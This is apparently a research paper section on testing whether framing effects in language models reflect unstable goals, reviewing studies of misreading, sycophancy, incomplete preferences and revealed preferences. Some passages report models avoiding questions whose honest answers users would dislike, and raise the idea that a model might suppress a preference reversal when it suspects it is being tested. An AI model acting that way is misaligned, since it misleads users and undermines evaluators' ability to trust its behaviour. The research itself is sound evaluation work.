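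## Shifts that come from misreading or from unsettled preferences

A model may have the same goal under both frames even when a framing shift isn't caused by what listeners infer from the wording. The model may have misread one of the frames, or it may never have ranked the options. Questions with a correct answer can reveal misreading, and slightly improving one option can reveal that the model hasn't ranked them.

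### Questions with a known answer

An experimenter can check for misreading by asking a control question under both frames, such as how many of the 600 people die in the outbreak if only 200 are saved. The requester's wishes can't affect the answer, though they might affect which programme the model should recommend. If the model answers 400 under the "die" wording and something else under the "saved" wording, it has probably misread the "saved" text. A correct answer is weaker evidence, because a model may understand a text when asked about it directly and still misread it when making a choice. The control should therefore use the same format as the choice and allow the same amount of reasoning.

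In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) tested six models on 300 comparisons with known answers. Each item described quantities such as two people's spending or working hours, and the model had to classify the second person's total as more than, less than or equal to the first's. Some prompts were neutral, while others included the word "more", "less" or "equal", either in the question or in a background remark such as "Person A often spends more".

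Shafiei and colleagues measured how often models gave a particular answer when it was wrong. With neutral prompts that opened with the question, the rate of wrong "more" answers ranged from 26% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 93% for a small Qwen model, so the effect of a cue word has to be measured against this baseline. Wrong "equal" answers were rare with neutral prompts, but their rate reached 94% when the prompt contained the word "equal".

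The models did not always repeat the cue. When the background remark came last, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly answered "more" in 58% of cases after a "less" remark and 25% after a "more" remark. Shafiei and colleagues suggest that associations with demographic groups might explain such reversals, but these figures come from prompts that mentioned no group. The model may have treated the remark as true. If Person A usually spends less, then Person B usually spends more, and the answer describes Person B.

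Letting the models reason freely brought most of these error rates below 30%. When they had to reason in a fixed format, they often did the sums correctly but used the cue's wording in their conclusion. For example, a model might write that Person A spends less than Person B when the expected label was "more". An experimenter who looks only at labels would mistake this for a failure to understand the problem.

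A model can also answer wrongly because it tends to agree with the user. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by asking questions in plain and negated forms. In one case, a customer wants to know whom to name in a small claim against a national chain. The correct answer to "Is this a courts question?" is yes, and to "This is not a courts question, correct?" it is no. A model that always agrees gets only the first right. The full set has about 54,000 leading questions on 756 situations in law, finance, medicine and household robotics.

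Nine open models answered the questions on law, finance and medicine. On multiple-choice questions, they were right 55% to 62% of the time with neutral wording, 70% to 90% when the question favoured the correct answer, and 48% to 62% when it favoured a wrong one. On yes-or-no questions, no model answered every version correctly for even one situation. This is a strict test, because each situation had about 63 such questions. A model that got 95% right, with errors at random, would answer them all correctly in only 4% of situations. The models' average accuracy on these questions, 52% to 61%, is more worrying, since guessing would give about 50%.

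Some of the negated questions are also ambiguous, because answering "no" could mean either that the statement is wrong or that this is not a courts question. Asking the model to name the category avoids the problem.

The errors were partly systematic. Phi-4 answered every multiple-choice version correctly for over a third of situations, which would be almost impossible if its errors were independent. They were concentrated in particular situations, so averaging over more runs would not remove them. The user's apparent opinion does not fully explain the errors. Mistral 7B was right 85% of the time when a neutral question came with a premise pointing to a wrong answer, but only 28% when the question itself named the wrong answer. A premise also hints at what the user believes, so the form of the question probably mattered more than the hint. Kim and colleagues did not let the models reason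 before answering, and the largest had 70 billion parameters, so stronger models may do much better.

### Negation in moral dilemmas

A model's answers to opposite statements about a moral dilemma should be consistent, even though the dilemma has no agreed answer. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and ran each prompt 30 times. In one dilemma, a repairman who can't afford his daughter's surgery could easily rob a store. The model had to agree or disagree with the statement that he should rob it or, in another version, the statement that he should not. Other versions also mentioned the goal of saving his daughter.

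| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% |

If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two rates of agreement, a consistent model that treats every action as either right or wrong has

$$p_0 + p_1 - 1 = 0$$

A model that agrees with whatever the user proposes has a positive score, but the small open models had a strongly negative one, so sycophancy is a poor explanation for their answers. Elkins and Chun call the pattern negation-blindness, since a model that overlooked the "not" would agree equally often with the "should" and "should not" statements. A model that habitually answered "disagree" would do the same, and the individual dilemmas fit negation-blindness badly. The small models agreed 52% of the time that the man should rob the store and never that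 he should not. In a dilemma about a soldier ordered to fire on a building, they always agreed that he should fire and always disagreed that he should not. Elkins and Chun describe this as ignoring the negation, but it is perfectly consistent by their own scoring.

Their human coding suggests a better explanation, which is that some models reached a verdict on the robbery but reported the opposite. The automatic scoring counted disagreement with "he should not rob the store" as support for robbery. Two annotators read 198 responses and found that 39 of the 102 scored as support did not support it. In 25 of the 39, the model's reasoning opposed the robbery. In the human coding, support was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not", a much smaller change than in the small models' scores. However, the models gave their decision before their reasoning, so some of the reasoning may have been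 an afterthought. Offering "rob the store" and "don't rob the store" as the answers would make such mix-ups less likely.

### Asking whether the frames are equivalent

An experimenter can also show the model both frames and ask whether one could be true without the other. If the model replies that "200 people will be saved" doesn't specify what happens to the other 400, it may have good reason to choose differently under the two frames. The test should include some pairs that differ in meaning, such as 200 saved and 300 dead out of 600, so that a model can't pass by calling every pair equivalent.

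This check should be run in a separate conversation, because seeing both frames could change the model's choice. The control questions are also needed, because a model may recognise that the frames are equivalent when it sees them side by side but still misread one of them on its own.

### What more reasoning can diagnose

Reasoning reduced errors in the number comparisons. In the moral dilemmas, the largest gap between any two wordings averaged 47 points for Grok 4.1 without reasoning and 20 points with it. A shift that shrinks with reasoning was not necessarily a misreading.

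A study of shopping agents shows why this is too simple. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents use a web browser to shop in a mock online grocery. The agents ran on six models and made 21,600 choices, each between two products. Some shops preselected one product, and others labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. The products were counterbalanced, so agents that ignored the nudge would have picked the favoured product about half the time.

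On average, agents kept the preselected product 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with a high reasoning setting. They chose the product with the satisfaction label 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with high reasoning. Results varied widely between models. Reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the preselected product from 84% to 48%, and raised GPT-5.4-mini's choice of the labelled product from 91% to 99%.

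Halimeh and colleagues compare this to fast and slow thinking in people, where defaults act on automatic responses and social cues act on reflection. A simpler explanation is that customer satisfaction is evidence about a product, while preselection is weak evidence at best. An agent that thinks harder about which product is better should therefore give more weight to satisfaction and less to preselection. For the same reason, a frame that carries information about the requester could have more effect when the model thinks longer, although neither nudge studied here is a pair of equivalent frames.

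The same increase in reasoning raised the models' accuracy at counting letters from 80% to 99%. Reasoning corrected simple slips while the satisfaction label's effect grew, so misreading is unlikely to explain that effect. A framing experiment can make the same comparison by running the control questions and the framed choices with and without reasoning. If accuracy on the controls improves but the framing shift doesn't shrink, misreading is probably not the cause. If accuracy improves and the shift shrinks, misreading is plausible, but reasoning may also have helped the model to calculate payoffs, as it seems to have done in the gambling experiments, or to recognise the test.

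Thinking harder also can't reveal a preference between options if the person doesn't have one. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, found that framing effects were no less common among people who had to justify their choices or among those who generally enjoy thinking hard.

### When neither option is best

A model that has understood both frames and inferred nothing from either may still have no reason to choose the same option each time. McKenzie and colleagues point out that description invariance assumes completeness, which means for any two options, a person either strictly prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If preferences are complete and contain no loops, one option in a set will nearly always be best, so choosing differently under two frames means choosing something worse at least once.

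McKenzie and colleagues see no good reason why rational preferences must be complete. Completeness would require everyone to have an exact price for everything, so that a hat might be worth buying at $14.37 but not at $14.38. Rationality doesn't require people to hold particular values, and they argue that it doesn't require those values to be precise either. Someone who has no ranking between two options still has to pick one. If the wording determines which one they pick, the choice isn't a mistake, because neither option was better.

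### The sweetening test

Indifference is an exact tie, so any improvement to one option breaks it. An absence of preference can survive a small improvement. Suppose a model compares treatments by their scores for effectiveness and comfort. Treatment A scores 5 and 5, while treatment B scores 4 and 7.5. If a point of effectiveness is worth $w$ points of comfort, A's advantage is

$$(5w + 5) - (4w + 7.5) = w - 2.5$$

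If the model's values set $w$ at exactly 2.5, the treatments tie. Raising A's effectiveness to 5.1 gives it an advantage of 0.25, so the model should choose A under either frame.

But suppose the model's values only narrow $w$ to between 2 and 3. A's advantage then ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and the improvement changes this range to −0.3 to 0.8. Neither treatment is better at every acceptable weight, so the wording could still affect which one the model chooses. A is better at every acceptable weight only once its effectiveness exceeds 5.25.

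Sampling makes the test harder to interpret. If two answers have equal scores, raising one score by 0.1 at temperature 1 increases that answer's share from 50% to only about 52%, so an exact tie can look like an absence of preference. The experimenter should therefore also offer the improved A against the original A. If the model picks the improved version 95% of the time, the improvement clearly affects its choices. A model that was indifferent between A and B should then pick the improved A over B about as often. If it does so only 55% of the time, an absence of preference is more likely, although the gap could also arise because nearly identical treatments are easier to compare than very different ones.

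### Imprecise and conflicting values

Preferences can be incomplete because values are imprecise, as with the treatment weights or a hat worth somewhere between $10 and $20. They can also be incomplete because values conflict. McKenzie and colleagues cite Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying home to support his mother. The two duties gave clear but opposite rankings, and he had no principle for choosing between them.

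Sweetening one option should affect the two cases differently. When values are imprecise, a large enough improvement to that option stops the wording from affecting the choice. Better army pay would probably not have helped Sartre's student decide, because neither of his duties was about pay.

When values conflict, a frame can also draw attention to one of them. The "saved" wording might emphasise guaranteeing that some people survive, and the "die" wording the chance that nobody dies. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that being able to see a problem from several such perspectives is part of rationality. But he does not explain simple risky-choice effects this way, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that showing that any particular framing effect has this cause would take much more work.

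### Letting the model decline to choose

Forcing a model to choose can hide that it has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs. When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so in 48% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. When those comparisons were dropped, the models' value rankings better predicted their forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7.

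This suggests that many of the forced comparisons were close to arbitrary. But even a model with a firm view in every actual case could sensibly answer "depends" when asked whether truthfulness matters more than privacy. Some models also gave neutral answers to nearly all the concrete dilemmas, which is better evidence of unsettled preferences, unless their training taught them to avoid taking sides.

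Experiments on people could help refine the test. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, let participants select several options at once and, in one treatment, select none. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, let participants pay a small cost to postpone choosing. Participants who could postpone were generally more consistent when they did choose, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than standard rational choice.

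A similar experiment could let a language model refer the outbreak decision to a human official, which would cause a short delay. Without the delay, the model might refer every decision. If the framing shift is large when the model must choose but nearly disappears among the choices it makes voluntarily, unsettled preferences are a likely cause. The experimenter should report how often the model refers the decision under each frame, since the wording may affect that too.

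### What people say when they see both frames

A person who has not ranked two options and lets the wording decide between them has no reason to regret the choice after seeing the other frame. Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, gave 31 students both versions of nine problems, then showed them each pair together and asked whether the two should be treated the same. On the outbreak problem, 65% had responded differently to the two versions, but only 10% thought the versions should be treated differently. Frisch called this a true framing effect because most students rejected the difference in their own answers.

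Her later results were more mixed. McKenzie and colleagues report that in two experiments she published in 1993, 31% and 53% of the people who showed a framing effect on the outbreak problem did not consider it an error.

McKenzie and colleagues also ran three experiments. In one, participants learned that a doctor could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick, and saw a pie chart of the results. Just over half thought it was in a patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's wording. In the ground beef experiment, 15% of participants changed their ratings when they saw the two descriptions together, mostly to make them match. Only 2% changed their ratings after reading arguments for and against treating the descriptions alike.

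The third experiment used the outbreak problem. Participants chose the certain programme 71% of the time under the gain frame and 55% under the loss frame, and about 20% of them answered the two versions differently. On a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), those participants gave responding differently an average rating of 1.3, while everyone else gave it 0.1. These ratings barely changed after participants read an argument that different perspectives can justify different choices and an argument against that view. The figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension test on the arguments.

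An experimenter can show a model its two answers to the two framings and invite it to revise them. If it changes one to match the other, it may be treating the difference as a mistake. If it responds that either choice is acceptable, it may have no preference between them. But the model could also treat the invitation as a hint that something is wrong, so the experimenter should sometimes show it two matching answers with the same invitation.

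### Why close calls still matter

A model that lets the wording settle every close call is predictable, and other people can exploit that even if no single choice is a mistake. Suppose a shopping agent's user values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, and the agent buys at any price in that range if the description is flattering. A seller who knows this can charge $19.99 every time, which is consistent with the user's values but nearly the highest price they allow.

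A series of choices can also leave a model worse off even if each choice is acceptable on its own. Suppose a model has chosen the improved treatment A, which scores 5.1 for effectiveness and 5 for comfort. One frame leads it to switch to B, and another leads it to switch from B to the original A. Its values permit both switches, but it ends up with a treatment that is less effective than its first choice and no more comfortable. McKenzie and colleagues concede that framing can produce such combinations in the laboratory, but doubt that they are common in ordinary life. An agent that makes thousands of purchases from sellers who can test different wordings may be more exposed to them.

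Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that people with incomplete preferences can avoid ever ending up worse off by keeping what they have until someone offers a clear improvement. *Choices without preferences* also defends arbitrary but coherent choices, such as settling a close call once and making later choices consistent with it. The first policy would stop the model from switching to B, and the second would stop it from switching back to the original A.

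Both policies depend on knowing what came before, but a language model that starts each conversation afresh may not know what it chose last time. A developer could give the model a record of its past choices or have it ask the user to decide when the options are close.

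## Which remaining sensitivity would count as evidence of unstable goals

A record of past choices can keep a model consistent when it has no preference between two options. It would help little if the model's strict preference reverses with the wording, because the record would only preserve whichever preference the first wording produced. To tell these two kinds of model apart, an experimenter has to examine residual sensitivity, the framing shift that remains after accounting for noise, misreading and intent inference.

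Residual sensitivity alone is weak evidence of an unstable goal, because the experimenter may have only partly removed one of those causes, or unsettled preferences could explain what remains. The evidence is much stronger if the shift meets six conditions.

### Six conditions and what each one excludes

The shift should exceed resampling noise and keep its direction across many wordings of each frame. Otherwise it could be noise or an effect of one particular wording. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) measured how strongly a default value in the prompt pulled the choices of seven models in two social dilemmas. Trivially rewording one sentence could change the pull on the same model from weak to strong.

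*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) shows how to check whether a framing effect depends on exact wording. The experiment gave models instructions ranging from prohibitive to permissive in bargaining and sales tasks. It then repeated the test with two new wordings of each instruction, using pass criteria fixed in advance. The average effects stayed within 20% of the originals. Prohibitions and permissions are not equivalent frames, but the same check works for equivalent ones.

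The shift should also persist after a disclosure that the model demonstrably understands, which rules out deliberate inference about intent as the cause. To check understanding, the experimenter can give the same disclosure in a separate conversation and ask how likely the requester is to favour each option. If the answer is the same under both frames, the model has applied the disclosure to at least that question. Having the model repeat the disclosure is not enough to show that it understands.

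The model could still infer intent automatically despite the notice. To count as evidence of unstable goals, the size of the remaining shift should therefore be unrelated to what the model infers from the same frames without the notice, and to what human listeners infer. In the comparison across items, only the intercept counts, which is the shift on frames from which people infer nothing.

To exclude misreading, the model should answer control questions correctly under both frames, in the same format as the choice.

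The opposed preferences should be strict, to rule out a model that has no ranking and chooses based on the wording alone. The experimenter should first find an improvement that makes the model choose whichever option is improved under a neutral wording, which gives both the number saved and the number who die. If the model then rejects the improved gamble under one frame and the improved certain programme under the other, the wording is overriding a ranking that the model otherwise has.

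Such reversals can lead to more deaths. Suppose two towns, each with 600 people, face outbreaks, and either gamble below has a 1-in-3 chance of success. The prompt about the first town mentions only lives saved. The model can save 200 people for certain, or take a gamble that saves 600 if it succeeds and 10 if it fails. The prompt about the second town mentions only deaths. The model can accept 390 deaths for certain, or take a gamble that leads to no deaths if it succeeds and 600 if it fails. A model that plays safe in the first town and gambles in the second saves 800 people in total if the gamble succeeds and 200 if it fails. The opposite choices would save 810 or 220.

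McKenzie and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which people's choices formed a worse combination in this way. They note that these choices violate dominance, a principle that does not assume that preferences are complete or that frames carry no information. But a model with no preference in either town could still end up with the worse pair, so the experimenter also needs the sweetening test.

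Finally, the reversal should appear when the model has to act on its choice, to rule out the possibility that wording changes only its stated preferences. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes an assessment by Eleos AI Research, which found that the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which tasks it would choose. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models perform better when success brings about an outcome they rank highly. It found no reliable effect, according to *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026). Stated goals were more reliable in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), where they generally matched what agents did in long simulations, but those agents were reporting goals that their instructions had given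 them.

A frame could also change an agent's behaviour without changing its goal, for example by leading it to consider only the next step. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) point out in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* that an agent may look selfish only because it fails to plan ahead. Their method estimates preferences together with limited planning, discounting of later outcomes and random lapses. Fitting it separately under each frame would help show which of these had changed.

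### A combined experiment with invented numbers

Suppose a model chooses between a cautious and a risky option in 400 independent runs per cell, each with a different problem. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Notice | Cautious, gain wording | Cautious, loss wording | Shift | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 3.4 |
| Placebo disclosure | 71% | 43% | 28 points | 3.4 |
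| Disclosure | 61% | 49% | 12 points | 3.5 |

The standard error of the shift without a notice is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{400} + \frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{400}} \approx 0.034$$

or 3.4 points. For the difference between the placebo and disclosure shifts, the two standard errors combine to $\sqrt{3.4^2 + 3.5^2}$, or about 4.8 points.

Disclosure removed 16 points (95% interval about 6.5 to 25.5). The placebo shift is close to the shift without a notice, so the placebo probably didn't exaggerate the inference. The shift in log-odds also fell by more than half, from 1.18 to 0.49, so a general move toward caution can't explain the drop. Intent inference is therefore a good explanation for the 16 points, provided the model didn't treat the notice as an instruction to ignore the wording.

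The remaining 12 points have an interval from about 5 to 19, so resampling noise is an unlikely explanation. But this calculation depends on having 400 different problems. If the experimenter had instead run eight problems 50 times each, and the true shift varied between problems with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{3.5^2 + \frac{15^2}{8}} \approx 6.3$$

and the interval would include zero. Even unlimited runs of the same eight problems would leave a standard error of 5.3 points, because they reveal nothing about how the model would answer a ninth. *AfriSyCo* (2026), which tests whether assertive follow-ups change models' answers to questions in African languages, handles this carefully. Its analysis resamples both the source material and the three families of prompts, and it warns that three families are too few to support conclusions about new prompts.

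To investigate the remaining 12-point shift, the experimenter picks 40 of the problems and runs each one 50 times per frame with the disclosure, using several new wordings. The next table shows two possible sets of results, both with an average shift of 12 points.

| Test | Small shift everywhere | Reversal in a few problems |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious choices under gain and loss wording | About 12 points apart in every problem | 98% and 2% in five problems, equal in the other 35 |
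| Control questions answered correctly | 97% under both frames | 97% under both frames |
| Stated chance that the requester favours caution | 51% and 50% | 51% and 50% |
| What human listeners infer from the frames | Unrelated to the size of the shift | Nothing, in the five problems |
| Improved option chosen under neutral wording | 95% | 96% in the five problems |
| Improved gamble chosen under gain wording | 94% | 5% in the five problems |
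| Improved cautious option chosen under loss wording | 95% | 6% in the five problems |
| Shift when the model carries out its choice | 11 points | 90 points in the five problems |

If changing the wording has only a small effect everywhere, the model still almost always takes the improved option. The wording affects only close calls, so unsettled preferences are the likely cause, and the experiment provides no good evidence of an unstable goal.

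When it has to act, the model that reverses in five problems rejects options that it chooses 96% of the time under neutral wording. This is evidence of an unstable goal in those problems. Because the experimenter chose them for their large shifts, the next step is to identify what they share, write new problems of the same kind and predict the model's choices in advance. The evidence would be strong if one ranking predicts the model's choices in 55 of 60 new problems under gain wording, and the opposite ranking predicts them equally well under loss wording.

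### What studies of models' preferences have tested

No published study seems to meet all six conditions. The advice experiment by Zhang and colleagues partly meets the noise condition, because the shift it found was larger than the variation between repeated answers and stayed the same size on average after a conversational rewrite. Most research on whether models have stable preferences addresses only one or two of the conditions.

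Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) controlled thoroughly for noise in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They collected over 1.2 million choices between pairs of countries or outcomes from five models, which chose either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For Llama 3.3 70B, choices between countries differed significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons between contexts (37%), 3 of 30 between paraphrases (10%) and 8 of 150 between temperatures (5%). At their significance level, about 5% of comparisons would differ significantly by chance alone.

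One result from Trhlik and colleagues looks like a reversed goal, but it has other possible explanations. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts. A ranking doesn't show how strong a preference is, so a slight improvement to one outcome might have reversed the order. The contexts are also different tasks, and a model may choose what suits an essay or a script. Trhlik and colleagues say they did not separate changed preferences from inferences about what users expect.

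They also report exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five rates was 2.47 times the smallest. Noise alone would produce some of this gap, because the largest of five noisy estimates is always above the smallest.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) separates the effects of option order, answer labels and eight scenario framings on choices between short-term and long-term rewards. Of the 30 models, some shifted by more than 20 points between framings, while others barely changed. Separating these effects helps rule out layout as the cause, but models may infer what the requester wants from framings such as "personal choice" and "long-term thinking emphasis".

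Wang and colleagues tested preferences through actions by having twenty models choose between two tasks, such as sorting a long or a short list, and then do the one they picked. More capable models had fewer circular preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The experiments compared different tasks, not equivalent descriptions of the same task, so they provide a method for testing preferences through actions but don't measure framing effects.

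Some of the circular preferences came from models that favoured whichever option was listed first or second. Wang and colleagues reasonably count these as incoherent, but a test for unstable goals needs to separate out position bias. When they excluded the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation between capability and circular preferences weakened from −0.67 to −0.60 for questions the models chose to answer. For professional tasks, the correlation after the exclusion was only −0.25 and could easily have been due to chance.

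Abels and colleagues found that preferences inferred from 15 standard tests did not consistently predict what models did in three social dilemmas, but a description of their preferences fitted to one dilemma helped predict behaviour in the others. It is therefore better to infer a stable goal from decisions similar to those that matter. Smolin and Wilder fitted a description to models' choices under two wordings of a decision, and it predicted the most capable models' choices under a third wording very well. Their instructions specified how bad each kind of error was, so the result concerns how consistently models apply a goal they are given, not whether they have stable goals of their own.

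Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, estimated the goals behind models' medical decisions. A model stated the probability that a patient was ill and, in a separate prompt, diagnosed the patient as ill or not ill, or deferred the decision. Yamin and colleagues then found the costs of a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained its decisions. Leaving deferral aside, a consistent decision-maker diagnoses illness when the probability $p$ satisfies

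$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed illness. The models were substantially but imperfectly consistent. They were poor at describing the costs that explained their own decisions, so asking a model whether its goal has changed would be a weak test. Yamin and colleagues checked that other ways of asking for the probability gave similar results. Estimating the costs separately under two equivalent frames would turn their method into a direct test of whether the goal changes.

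### When disclosure does not stop the inference

A shift that survives disclosure could come from a stubborn habit of inference, as it may have done for people in the basketball experiment.

A sceptic could object that models may have learned habits that human listeners don't share. The best reply is that such a habit should produce shifts only where the wording is informative, which the experimenter can check by comparing the model with human listeners. The experimenter can then check whether the frame changed the model's beliefs or how it used them.

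Suppose a model treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, so it diagnoses illness when the probability is above 20%. If a change of frame raises its estimate from 15% to 25%, the diagnosis changes even though the goal stays the same. If the estimate is 25% under both frames but the threshold moves from 20% to 50%, the model treats the two errors as equally bad under the second frame. Inferences about the patient can't easily explain that shift, unless the model's stated probability leaves out something that affects its decision.

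### Goals to serve the requester and goals about outcomes

A model whose constant goal is to satisfy the requester may recommend the certain programme to one person and the gamble to another. A model whose goal is a particular outcome, such as saving as many people as possible, should recommend the same programme to both people unless they know different things.

There is some evidence that models have goals of the first kind. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 of their models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not welcome. The average penalty was 310 Elo points, which means that models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. The blog post *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 cited benefit to the user in 73% of its choices in a welfare test, compared with at most 48% for other models.

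Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview illustrate how such a goal could look unstable. The model chose between improvements to its own situation and outcomes such as saving a user several hours. Across 30 rewordings and reorderings of each choice, its answers differed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. It preferred the improvement 59% of the time under a neutral prompt and 83% when it was told that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team. The second prompt identifies who is asking, so the two prompts are not equivalent frames. The change could reflect a wish to please the team or a belief that the team would take the answer seriously.

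Someone could attribute almost any shift to the requester's wishes by claiming that the model inferred some wish. The experimenter can test this explanation by stating the wish. If the user asks under both frames for the programme that saves the most people on average, a model that follows the user's wishes should pick the improved programme both times. If its choice still reverses, those wishes are a poor explanation, unless the model treats the request as possibly insincere.

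*Social Priors* (2026) describes another design, in which the same task appears in versions that differ only in who benefits: a user needs the result, a third party will use it, the model does it for its own interest, or nobody will read it. The model has to do the task it picks. If a framing shift appears when a user needs the result but disappears when nobody will read it, the model is probably serving the user. If the shift is the same in every version, it more likely involves a goal about outcomes.

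A model can have a stable goal of serving its requester and still worry a developer. It pursues whatever its current requester seems to want, so tests with one kind of requester may not predict its behaviour with another.

### Stable values that look like unstable goals

A shift that always goes in the same direction might reflect a stable value. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested was risk averse. The caution about bets in Smolin and Wilder's experiments may reflect that risk aversion.

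Ordinary risk aversion can't explain a shift in the outbreak problem, since it favours the certain programme under both wordings. An aversion to options described as causing certain deaths could explain it. This aversion would be stable in the sense that anyone who knew the wording could predict the choice. But the model would be ranking descriptions instead of outcomes, so its ranking of the outcomes would still reverse when the wording changed. The aversion should therefore count as an unstable goal about outcomes, though a developer can find and correct a predictable reversal more easily than an erratic one.

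The wording might also change which character the model plays. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) argues that the preferences a model displays may belong to the persona it adopts. This would fit a result in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, where models' ratings of their own welfare changed dramatically when the prompt was reworded without changing its meaning, yet were consistent with one another within each version.

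If the "die" wording evoked a bolder persona, each persona could have a stable goal. The model's goal would still be unstable in the behavioural sense, because the same system would pursue opposite outcomes in response to words that carry no relevant information. Personas would explain how the reversal happens and suggest where the developer could look for a remedy.

### When no shift remains

If disclosure removes the whole shift, the model may only be obeying the notice. The blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* similarly argues that when Claude's answers to welfare questions stay the same however an evaluator frames them, this is consistent with a persona that says what it thinks testers want to hear. A model whose preference reverses with wording could likewise suppress the reversal when a notice about wording suggests it is being tested.

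Hwang and colleagues report that simple prompt-level remedies increased framing sensitivity in their models, so a prompt meant to reduce sensitivity doesn't always do so. But a model whose shift did disappear might still have been obeying the notice. Removing the notice wouldn't settle this, because the shift could return through ordinary intent inference.

A better test omits the notice and uses frames from which listeners infer nothing. The prompts should look like ordinary requests, and the model should have to act on its answer. Under these conditions, intent inference predicts little or no shift in the model's choices, whereas an unstable goal that the notice had suppressed should affect them again. If the choices stay the same across many such problems, obedience to the notice can't be the reason.
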